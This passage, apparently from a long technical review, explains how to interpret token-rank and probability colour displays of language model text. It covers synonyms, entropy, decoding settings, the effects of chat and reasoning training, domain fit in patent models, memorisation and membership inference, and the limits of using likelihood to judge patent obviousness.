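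The first piece of a word can mislead as well, because its probability covers every word that starts with it. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, give the unfinished sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The five most likely next tokens under one of their models were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony". They suggest that "h" may begin "hive" and "was" may begin "wasp". The probability of "h" would then include "hive", "hornet" and any other word the model could build on it. So the rank of a first piece can make a word look more expected than it was.

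### Different words for one idea

Synonyms have the opposite effect, making an expected idea look doubtful. Suppose the next word should be an adjective, and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.25, "big" 0.18, "large" 0.17 and "huge" 0.15. "Red" ranks first, but the three words for large size have a combined probability of 0.50, twice that of "red". A probability display would show each of the three as unlikely, and a rank display would put them all behind "red".

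*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named this effect and studied it in multiple-choice tests, which are usually scored by picking the answer with the highest probability. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, leaving less for the listed answer. GPT-3 also chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

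Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation on a set of questions about causes and effects. One question was whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. GPT-3 gave the crowd the higher probability. It gave log-probabilities of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and −20 to "it was 3:30AM", so two nearly identical answers differed in probability by a factor of about 55. The researchers then put each cause first and scored the same statement after it, that the bar closed, so the wordings of the answers no longer competed for probability. The statement now had a higher probability after the late hour than after the crowd, and its log-probability was about −12 for both ways of stating the time.

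That example shows the mechanism clearly, but the overall scores are mixed. Holtzman and colleagues correct the usual method by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a stock phrase such as "because", so that an answer is no longer penalised for wording that is rare everywhere. For the largest model, this raised accuracy on the original questions from 85.2 to 89.2 per cent. They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason the usual method does worse than theirs. Yet reversing the questions raised the usual method's accuracy for only four of the eight models they tested, lowered it for three, including the largest, and left one unchanged.

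*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of all the ways to express an answer, minus the probability of the listed way. For "big" in the adjective example, that is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The paper also notes that competition cannot change a model's answer if the total probability of unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

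If the top-ranked token has more than half the probability, no group of synonyms among the other tokens can have a higher combined probability. If it has less than half, such a group might, so the top-ranked token may not express the most likely idea.

The distinction matters for a use that Lee proposes for patent models. Patent law requires that an invention not be obvious, and Lee asks whether improbable tokens could help measure that. The difficulty is that replacing "duct" with "conduit" moves the token from first place to fifth but changes the invention little, if at all.

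### Open wording and open content

Entropy also rises when the model is uncertain only about wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely, so the entropy is high although the choice barely affects what follows. To find the choices that matter, its method tries each alternative token and has the model continue from there.

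Researchers disagree about how many high-entropy tokens mark real decisions. Wang and colleagues call them "forking tokens", because many are words like "however", "suppose" and "thus" that can change the direction of an argument. In their experiments, making the model's choices less random at these tokens lowered its mathematics scores more than doing so elsewhere. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, and that many only varied the phrasing or the calculation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this literature and finds no consensus on what entropy captures.

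Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, explain part of the disagreement. When a model writes out its reasoning, the distribution at each position mixes the choice between a connective such as "wait" and a word of content with the choices of which connective and which content. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

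H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

They construct an example with two positions. Between two steps of reasoning, the model might or might not write a connective, and several would do, but the content that follows is almost settled (entropy 0.08). In the middle of a calculation, the content is much less certain (entropy 1.34). Total entropy is still higher between the steps, so colouring the text by entropy would draw the reader's attention there instead of to the calculation.

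How often this happens depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane took the fifth of positions with the highest entropy and measured the share whose entropy came mainly from connectives and formatting. It was 26 to 41 per cent in models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, and at most 3 per cent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

### Model ranks and human expectations

The colours show how highly the model ranked each token, which may differ from what readers would have expected. Psychologists measure readers' expectations with the cloze task, in which many people complete the same unfinished sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who gave it.

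Jacobs and Grobol compared human answers with the predictions of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing collection of 3,085 English sentence openings, nearly all seven to ten words long, with at least 100 human answers to each. If the tokenizer split an answer, they used only the first piece. The best-matching model's ranks had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That model consistently ranked likely human answers too low.

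It also gave them too little probability, averaging about 0.25 for words that three people in four had supplied. A token with a probability of 0.25 ranks fourth at worst, so GLTR would colour it green, while LLM-FACETS, the probability display for auditors, would colour it orange. GLTR is closer to the human expectation here because green covers the top ten ranks.

An earlier study, *Large-scale cloze evaluation …* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), used the same sentences with a smaller model, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and found a larger mismatch between the human and model rankings. The model ranked people's most common answer first only 28 per cent of the time. It also ranked rare human answers too high.

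These results need not conflict with those of Shlegeris and colleagues, because the cloze studies measure agreement with people, while Shlegeris and colleagues measured success at predicting a text. Their participants guessed the next token correctly 29 per cent of the time, about half as often as GPT-3. They typed one guess at a time and saw the right token before making the next. The seven people who made over 500 guesses each scored between 26 and 32 per cent, so practice made little difference.

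The models' lead over people narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the total. They could not tell whether this was because people struggled with word pieces or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A second experiment asked people for probabilities instead of single guesses. Fifty-four participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. They chose one of eleven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, for the chance that a given candidate was the original. From 1,640 judgements, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people are worse than this model at predicting the next token. The estimate may understate people's ability, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and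 eleven values are a coarse scale.

A model can therefore predict web text better than people do and still rank the candidates differently. It is uncertain how far the cloze results apply to current chat models. Jacobs and Grobol tested one family of models trained only to predict text, and warn that their findings may not hold for systems trained further with reinforcement learning.

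## How generation settings and training shape the colours

The colours of generated text depend on the decoding rule as well as the model's predictions. They also depend on training, because chat and reasoning models usually concentrate their probability on fewer tokens than models trained only to predict text. Both can make a text look more certain than the model's knowledge of the subject warrants.

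### Decoding rules and ranks

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so a rank display shows every generated token in the same colour. An answer about the capital of France looks the same as one about the population of an obscure village in 1820, even though the capital's name may have had a probability close to 1 while each digit of the population was little better than a guess.

Top-k sampling limits how far down a token can rank. With k = 40, GLTR can show only green and yellow if the same model generates and scores the text, because red starts at rank 101. A different scoring model may rank some tokens further down, though perhaps not many if the two models are related. When Gehrmann and colleagues used a smaller GPT-2 to score a text from a larger one, no token was purple and very few were red.

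With top-p sampling, the number of available tokens varies by position. At p = 0.9, the settled position from the previous section has one available token, because the first choice has a probability of 0.96. The open position has 18. A token at rank r is available only if the r − 1 tokens above it have a combined probability below p. In text sampled this way at temperature 1, a token that isn't rank 1 can therefore appear only where the first choice had a probability below 0.9.

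Temperature doesn't exclude any rank, but it changes how often each one occurs. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / [sum of p(v)^(1/T) over every token v]

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the toy probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

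The size of the effect depends on the position. Here is the chance of drawing the rank 1 token at the settled and open positions.

| Temperature | Settled position | Open position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.055 |

Temperature has little effect at the open position, where the tokens are already almost equally likely. At the settled position, a temperature of 2 gives a third of the draws to tokens that originally had a probability of 0.001 each. A low-ranked token may therefore result from a high temperature at a position where one token was originally much more likely than the rest.

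Berry's LLMbench can run one prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer about Calvino had 456 words and a lexical diversity of 48 per cent at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), compared with 382 words and 61 per cent at temperature 2. The comparison is only an illustration, because there was one answer per temperature and shorter texts repeat fewer words anyway.

### What the colours of generated text can still show

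Under plain sampling, the chance that a token is not rank 1 equals one minus the probability of the model's first choice. A single token is little evidence of that probability, but a long passage can be used to estimate its average. If 40 of 100 tokens are not rank 1, the first choices had an average probability of around 0.6, give or take about 0.05. Passages with many lower-ranked tokens therefore tend to be those where the model had several good candidates.

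A reader needs to know the decoding settings to interpret the colours. At temperature 0.5, the first choice in the toy distribution comes up 66% of the time although the model gave it 50%, so the colours make the model look more confident than it was. With greedy decoding, every token has rank 1, so the ranks contain no information and a reader needs the probabilities or the list of alternatives.

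Supplied text written by a person does not show this effect, because no decoding rule limited the writer's choice of words. Changing the temperature would not alter its ranks, because temperature does not change the order of the tokens. If a machine wrote the text, it keeps traces of the decoding rule, which some detection methods rely on.

### How chat training narrows the distribution

A base model has learned only to predict text. Companies turn it into a chat model through further training stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference training, it learns to favour the kinds of answer that judges prefer.

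Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect of these stages with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp(average entropy)

The branching factor is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. It would be 2.8 for the toy distribution, 1.3 for the settled position and 20 for the open one. At temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, base Llama models had a branching factor roughly two to five times that of their chat versions. The gap could be wider at the start of an answer, with a branching factor of about 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the chat model.

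Studies disagree about which training stage narrows a model's predictions more. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured an average entropy of 1.175 in the base version of the chat model Zephyr, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after preference training, so preference training had the larger effect. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, where it reduced the branching factor by 42 per cent and preference training reduced it by 21 per cent. In the 13-billion version, preference training had the larger effect. The amount of narrowing seems to depend on the training recipe and the size of the model.

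A low temperature can hide most of the difference between base and chat models. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version, so text from either would probably look much the same in a rank display. When they raised the temperature to 1 and removed the top-p limit, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, and the chat model's only from 78.5 to 75.9. An 8-billion-parameter chat model lost more accuracy than the 70B chat model, dropping from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent, so chat training doesn't always make a model robust to its settings.

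The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and chat models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model's own text accumulated. Even continuations of random strings showed the decline. If the end of a generated answer is more uniformly green than its beginning, this is probably because the model had more of its own text to continue from, and isn't evidence that it knew more about the later points.

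### Confident openings

A narrow distribution for the first word of an answer may have little to do with quality. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave models school-level mathematics problems and recorded the distribution for the first token, typically a word such as "First" or "Let". They then forced each model to start with its 20th-ranked token and let it finish normally.

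| Model | Probability at rank 1 | Correct, rank 1 opening | Correct, rank 20 opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, chat version | 0.995 | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 0.653 | 87.7% | 85.4% |

The chat version of Gemma gave its 20th choice for the first word a probability of about 0.0000003, yet starting with that word made no appreciable difference to accuracy. The base version had a much flatter distribution, but its accuracy fell from 70.0 per cent with the first choice to 55.3 per cent with the 20th. Post-training greatly strengthened Gemma's preference for one opening, while the advantage of that opening disappeared. A display would mark the chat model's first word as almost certain because of a habit of phrasing.

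### Small changes of rank in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Much of their training is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes the successful ones more probable. This can also narrow what the model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained this way. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

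Most of the ranking stays the same, however. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two trained versions, using text that the trained versions had written. One version's next-token probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions. Where they clearly differed, the trained version's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of cases. For the other version, the figures were more than 98 per cent and over 90 per cent.

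GLTR would colour nearly all of those first choices green under either model. Lee's patent tool, which separates rank 1 from ranks 2 to 10, would show more of the change. Yet the differences had a large effect on accuracy. One trained version solved 25.5 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the team replaced about 5 per cent of its tokens, or some 29 per response, with the base model's choices, accuracy fell below 8.3 per cent, roughly the base model's level.

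Zhang and colleagues did the opposite with their smaller model. They generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Two models can therefore produce very similar colours and differ greatly in ability.

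### Why final answers look certain

By the time a reasoning model states its answer, the working is part of the context. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model only has to repeat the number, and "42" gets rank 1 with a probability near 1. Any uncertainty about whether to add or multiply affected much earlier tokens.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, traced this in GPT-3.5, an older model that they prompted to reason step by step. For one question, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", the start of the name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from that point almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer. The model's estimated confidence rose from about 40 per cent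 at the first token to about 100 per cent at the last.

In a physics question, the answer depended on one digit. The model gave "9" a probability of 0.54 and "8" a probability of 0.29, and continued with 9.8 metres per second squared, although the equation in its previous sentence works out to 8.9, the correct option. A rank display would colour the wrong digit as a first choice. A probability display would show some doubt at that digit, but little at the final answer.

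The point where the answer settles varies between models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the model's confidence in its final answer through the working and found that it usually jumped at a single sentence. In Gemma 4 26B the jump often came after 13 to 23 per cent of the working, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Colouring only the last part of the working would therefore often miss the uncertain stretch as well.

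Repetition can make a model appear more certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked models that handle images and text to reason and answer repeatedly, keeping the earlier rounds in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1. On a separate set of questions, answers that appeared more often in the reasoning tended to have higher probabilities, even when they were wrong. If a company hides the reasoning and returns probabilities only for the answer, a display can colour only the answer, where doubt is least likely to appear.

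### Tokens where a response can branch

Bigelow and colleagues looked for the points in a response where the final answer could have changed. They generated a response by greedy decoding, then returned to each position and sampled 30 continuations from every alternative token with a probability of at least 0.05, up to ten tokens per position. They recorded the final answers and used a statistical test to find abrupt changes in the distribution of answers along the response.

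They applied this to 30 examples from each of seven tasks. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 63 per cent of responses had at least one abrupt change. The share was 43 per cent for general knowledge questions, 27 per cent for school-level mathematics and zero for tracking coin flips. Some changes came at unremarkable tokens. In one calculation, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by". Because the original responses came from greedy decoding, a rank display would show all these branching points in the same colour as the rest of the text.

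Thirty continuations are a small sample, so some of the movement between positions was noise. A follow-up paper, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), sampled 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, using a Llama 3 chat model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters. For the reasoning model, it resampled at each sentence instead of each token. With more samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere but still changed sharply at a few points. This supports the existence of branching points but suggests that most individual tokens have little influence on the answer.

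Resampling took around a million tokens per response in the first study. Entropy is a guide that needs far less computation, since a program can calculate it from the distributions the model has already produced. Wang and colleagues call the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", and tested whether they matter for training. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems in the usual way, then repeated the training with updates only from these tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 45.6 to 56.7 per cent, while the 8-billion model's barely changed (25.4 to 26.3). Training on the other four-fifths alone gave much worse results.

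Training also left the model uncertain in mostly the same places. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 per cent of the highest-entropy positions were the same before and after. But *Sparse but Critical* found that one of its two training methods also altered predictions the base model had been confident about, so entropy does not identify every position that training changes.

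## Reading the colours as a sign of domain fit

When many tokens in a supplied text fall far down the ranking, the scoring model predicted the text badly. One possible reason is poor domain fit, meaning the text differs in subject or style from the model's training text. Lee's experiments allow a check on this reading because Lee trained models only on patents, then used them to score both patents and a made-up news story about unicorns.

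### Ranks as keystrokes saved

The seven models, all called PatentGPT-J, learned from United States patents dated 1976 to 2020. To compare them, Lee turned ranks into a single figure, the autocomplete effectiveness ratio. It is the share of keystrokes that someone typing out a text would save by picking from the model's ten most likely tokens at each position:

AE = (keystrokes without autocomplete − keystrokes with autocomplete) / keystrokes without autocomplete

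Without autocomplete, every character takes one keystroke. With it, a token of L characters takes one keystroke at rank 1, the smaller of n and L at any rank n from 2 to 10, and L beyond rank 10.

If "transmission" is a single token, it takes 1 keystroke at rank 1, 4 at rank 4 and 12 at rank 50, while "of" never takes more than 2. The ratio therefore depends mostly on long tokens.

Claim 1 of patent 11,248,512, the one with the exhaust duct, has 802 characters. The 456-million-parameter model ranked 89 of the claim's tokens first, and these take 89 keystrokes. Tokens ranked second to tenth take another 120, and the rest take 147. The total is 356, so the ratio is (802 − 356) / 802, or 55.6 per cent.

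Even a perfect model could not reach 100 per cent, because each token requires at least one keystroke. The highest possible ratio is 1 − (tokens ÷ characters). That is 80 per cent if tokens average five characters and 67 per cent if they average three, so a tokenizer that cuts words into small pieces lowers the ratio even when every prediction is right.

The ratio also depends on how keystrokes are counted, so two ratios are comparable only if they use the same counting rule. In a follow-up study, *The Effectiveness of Bidirectional Generative Patent Language Models*, Lee (2022) replaced the arrow keys with the digits 0 to 9, so that any token in the top ten takes one keystroke. On the same claims, the ratio for the 1.6-billion-parameter model rose from 57.0 to 63.1 per cent.

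### From patents to unicorns

Lee's first test used 500 independent claims, which stand on their own, from patents granted in early 2022. The second used another 500 claims, including dependent ones, which add detail to an earlier claim. The third used a single passage of 490 characters about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Here are the shares of keystrokes saved with five of the models.

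| Parameters | First 500 claims | Second 500 claims | Unicorn passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 56.2% | 54.9% | 18.2% |
| 1.6 billion | 56.7% | 55.3% | 16.7% |
| 456 million | 56.8% | 55.2% | 16.7% |
| 128 million | 50.1% | 48.5% | 10.8% |
| 115 million | 36.0% | 35.8% | 8.8% |

The largest model's ratio was 38 percentage points lower on the unicorn passage than on the first set of claims. The model, tokenizer and counting rule were the same, so the difference must come from the text. Even the weakest model's ratio on patents was about twice the largest model's on the unicorn passage. With the largest model, tokens outside the top ten, which Lee's tool colours red, made up 18 per cent of the characters in the claims and 55 per cent of those in the passage. Poor domain fit is a likely cause, since a model trained only on patents has had little chance to learn how a news story continues.

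But one short passage cannot show how large the effect is. If one eleven-letter token moved from outside the top ten to rank 1, the ratio for the passage would rise from 18.2 to 20.2 per cent. The same change would barely affect the ratio for the first set of claims, which has 643,646 characters. Lee's result also does not show how much the ratio varies between news stories.

The passage is also an odd choice because it mixes human and machine prose. It comes from a sample of GPT-2's output that OpenAI published, but Gehrmann and colleagues identify its first two sentences in a footnote as the prompt, which a person wrote. GPT-2 wrote only the other three. The passage's subject is deliberately absurd, so a general model might rank many of its words far down too, but Lee did not score it with one.

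The small differences between the larger models are less reliable than the drop. Lee took the 456-million-parameter model's narrow lead over the 6-billion one as a sign that bigger patent models may be unnecessary. In the follow-up, with the original counting rule and the same 500 claims, the 6-billion model led by 57.0 to 56.5 per cent.

The follow-up also tested fit to a narrower domain. Lee trained two of the models further on patents from a single class, which covers machine learning and related computing, and scored 1,000 claims from that class. The ratio rose only from 60.9 to 62.9 per cent for the smaller model and from 61.3 to 62.0 per cent for the larger, although Lee had expected a much bigger gain. The ratio can distinguish patents from text about unicorns, but it may be barely sensitive to differences between fields of technology.

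### Other reasons for tokens far down the ranking

Some of the red in the unicorn passage comes from the patent tokenizer, which split "mystery" into "my" and "stery" and also split "scientist" and "herd". This is a kind of domain misfit in the tokenizer, but a model can still predict a subject well when its tokenizer splits the subject's terms awkwardly.

Length affects the colours because the first tokens of any text have little context. In the patent claims, the share of tokens at rank 1 rose with position. The first 500 claims averaged about 1,290 characters, more than two and a half times the length of the unicorn passage, so a larger part of the unicorn passage had little text before it. The start of a claim is also easy to predict, since nearly all claims open with "1. A" or "1. An".

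Names and numbers are hard to predict in any domain. Nothing before "Ovid's Unicorn" points to Ovid, and a model trained entirely on sports reports would still have trouble predicting the score of a match that wasn't in its training data. A page with many names can therefore have many red tokens even when the model was trained on plenty of similar text. When Gehrmann and colleagues scored a *New York Times* article with GPT-2, they found far more red and purple than in GPT-2's own writing, although newspaper English is not unusual for a model trained on web pages.

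An unusual style has a similar effect. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives with rewrites of them by three AI systems. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which is based on probability rather than rank and is lower for more predictable text. Under the smallest version of GPT-2, the originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rewrites kept the subjects of the stories, so much of the change came from how they were told.

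### Boilerplate, repetition and memory

Tokens can also rank near the top for several reasons. Patent claims are full of stock phrases such as "the system comprising" and "in fluid communication with", which a model can predict without any information about the invention. Claims also repeat words, such as "aperture", which occurs nine times in the exhaust-duct claim.

Patent law encourages this repetition. According to the US patent office's guidance for its examiners, *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, a reference to "the lever" can make a claim unclear if no lever has appeared earlier. In *A novel approach to measuring the scope of patent claims*, the patent attorney Ragot (2023) compares the terms of a claim to variables in a computer program, which must keep the same names throughout. A model can therefore save many keystrokes by copying names from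 earlier in the claim. A general model may do this as well as a patent model, so part of the 56.8 per cent may have little to do with training on patents.

A model can also reproduce a templated sequence perfectly even if the sequence was not in its training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes reciting a stored text from reconstructing one from a template, for example by continuing a numbered list of chapters.

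True memorisation looks the same on the screen. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested whether models would continue 50 tokens of a book with the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of an exact continuation was extremely high throughout some books, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. If that probability is above one half, each of the 50 tokens must also have a probability above one half, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so every token is at rank 1. The uniform colour would show that the model has stored the passage, but not that it can predict a new novel equally well.

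Distinguishing memorised passages from boilerplate requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not been trained on the document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained with and without a given text. Documents built on a common template generally had low memorisation scores, because near-identical copies remained in the training data when one was removed. Unconventional text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages, had the highest scores. An ordinary display uses only one model, so it cannot make this comparison.

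### Can likelihood show what a model has read?

Across many texts, likelihood reflects familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements under the open model OLMo correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occur in its public training data. For other models, whose training data is not available, the paper therefore uses perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. It examines how well these models' internal signals separate true from false statements as the wording becomes less familiar.

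Evidence about particular passages is much weaker. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) cut highly predictable stretches of model output into six-token windows and searched the training data for exact matches. Only some windows had matches, so a run of very likely tokens is a reason to search for a source but does not prove that there is one.

Privacy researchers have tested this directly through membership inference, which means determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known methods, which compares the target model's loss on a text (its average surprisal) with the losses of reference models, some trained with the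 text and some without it.

The researchers measured success as the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models and typical training, in which the model trains on each text once, the results ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. Repetition made detection easier. For a small model, the result rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the training set and trained on it twice.

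Simpler methods that use only the target model's own probabilities often barely beat guessing in controlled tests. Some earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the unseen texts in those papers came from after the model's training date. Newer texts differ in subject and wording, so the methods may have detected this difference rather than whether the model had trained on a text. A rank display gives less information than any of these methods, and even the best of them cannot prove that the model trained on a page, so a green page does not prove it either.

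### Unlikely tokens and non-obvious inventions

Lee suggests a more ambitious use of the colours, as a possible guide to originality. US law refuses a patent if, before the filing date, the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was already known. Lee asks whether a model trained on past patents could stand in for this hypothetical person. Whatever the model generates with high probability might then count as obvious, and unlikely tokens might point to something non-obvious. Lee leaves these questions open for legal scholars.

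Research on scientific papers gives the idea some support. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open models to measure the perplexity of abstracts from more than two million papers published just after the models' training dates. Perplexity was higher for papers in year-end lists of breakthroughs and for papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that perplexity reflected more than word choice.

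But the result is too weak to use for judging individual papers. The most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most disregarded. Perplexity also correlated with reviewers' average ratings, but for at least one model the correlation was only 0.03, which explains about a thousandth of the variation. In the humanities the pattern reversed, and the least surprising work was the most celebrated. These figures are for whole abstracts, where the effects of single words partly average out, but the colour of one token reflects a single prediction.

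Wording is a bigger problem in patents. The USPTO's guidance describes applicants as "their own lexicographers", free to use almost any term they define clearly. Ragot claims a pencil with an eraser on its end in 17, 20 and 26 words, all with the same legal scope. Ragot also notes that if hundreds of practitioners drafted a claim for one invention, they would rarely produce two identical texts. Many word choices, such as "duct" or "conduit", can change the colours without changing the invention.

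Ragot also gives improbability a different legal meaning. On this account, an improbable claim is a narrow one, and its scope is

scope = 1 / (−log p(claim))

Each extra condition adds tokens, which makes the claim less probable. If the drafter adds that a metal sleeve holds the eraser to the pencil, the claim becomes narrower and less probable, even though the sleeve may be an obvious way to attach an eraser. The probability therefore cannot measure both narrowness and originality unless something else separates the two. Ragot tested several ways of estimating the probability on series of gradually narrowed claims. Large language models did better than word and character frequencies, which did better than simple counts.

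Lee also relies on *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), in which the Supreme Court said that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it yields only predictable results. Lee asks whether likely tokens could count as familiar elements. But the USPTO asks examiners to determine whether a skilled person would have predicted the results of the combination. A description of two well-known chemicals could use only ordinary words even if no chemist would have predicted the result of combining them.

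The legal test also requires comparing the invention with the prior art, which a display does not do. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, examiners establish what was already known, how the invention differs from it and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. A difference alone does not make an invention non-obvious, because the skilled person has ordinary creativity and is "not an automaton". Lee's models could also have learned from documents that the skilled person could not yet have read, since a patent granted in early 2022 may have been filed well before the end of 2020. In Europe, Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues consider in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* whether the skilled person would consult a historic language model, which would at least match the filing date.

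Lee's data cannot settle the matter, because all the claims came from granted patents and so had already been judged non-obvious. A proper test would also need rejected claims, and even then the right answers would be uncertain. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) describes obviousness as the requirement that leaves examiners the most discretion, so two examiners could decide the same application differently.

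Recent work on AI and patent examination has models search and read the prior art instead of measuring how likely a claim's words are. *PANORAMA* (2025) tested language models on 8,143 US examination records. They were fairly good at finding relevant documents and passages but struggled to judge novelty and non-obviousness. In *Novel or Not?* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5, found fewer than half of the documents that human examiners had cited. Perritt (2026) is more optimistic and describes current AI as close to an examiner's competence in analysing obviousness. That would support asking a model to reason about an invention, but not judging the invention from token ranks.

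AI may also change the standard itself. Ni (2026) argues in *The Struggling Hypothetical* that AI drug discovery makes it uncertain what the person of ordinary skill can do, which risks distorting the threshold for non-obviousness.

### A fairer test of domain fit

To test whether a patent model fits patents, one would compare texts that differ in domain and as little else as possible. One could compare descriptions of machines in patents with magazine articles about similar machines, keeping the lengths equal and the numbers of names similar. All the texts should date from after the model's training, so that it has not memorised them. Leaving out the first hundred tokens of each passage removes those with the least context. Scoring only the first occurrence of each word shows how much of the result depends on repetition.

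The test also needs many passages of each kind, because the spread between them shows whether a difference in averages could be due to chance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) has a suitable scale, with 192 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and 72 settings based on random sampling. It applies four measures of difference, each averaged over three models.

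Finally, a general model should score the same passages as a baseline. Let P be the patent model and G the general one:

domain effect = (P on patents − P on articles) − (G on patents − G on articles)

Suppose a patent model saves 56 per cent of keystrokes on patents and 20 per cent on articles, while a general model saves 48 per cent and 36 per cent. The patent model's gap is 36 points, but the general model has a gap of 12 points on the same texts, probably because patents are more repetitive. The remaining 24 points come from the patent model's training and tokenizer together.

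Lee expected PatentGPT-J to beat two general models, GPT-J and BLOOM, on patents, but left the comparison for later work. GPT-J would be an imperfect baseline because its training data included the background sections of US patents. Different tokenizers also complicate such comparisons. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a membership test that compares two models' probabilities token by token, and its accuracy falls almost to chance when their tokenizers do not match. For models with different tokenizers, a safer measure is the total surprisal of each passage divided by its number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

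## Reading the colours as a sign of machine authorship

A mostly green page in GLTR may mean that a machine wrote the text. Experiments by Gehrmann and colleagues support this reading for the text generators of 2019. Ranks have since become a weak sign of machine authorship, and relying on them can lead to false accusations against people who write predictable prose.

### GLTR's hypothesis

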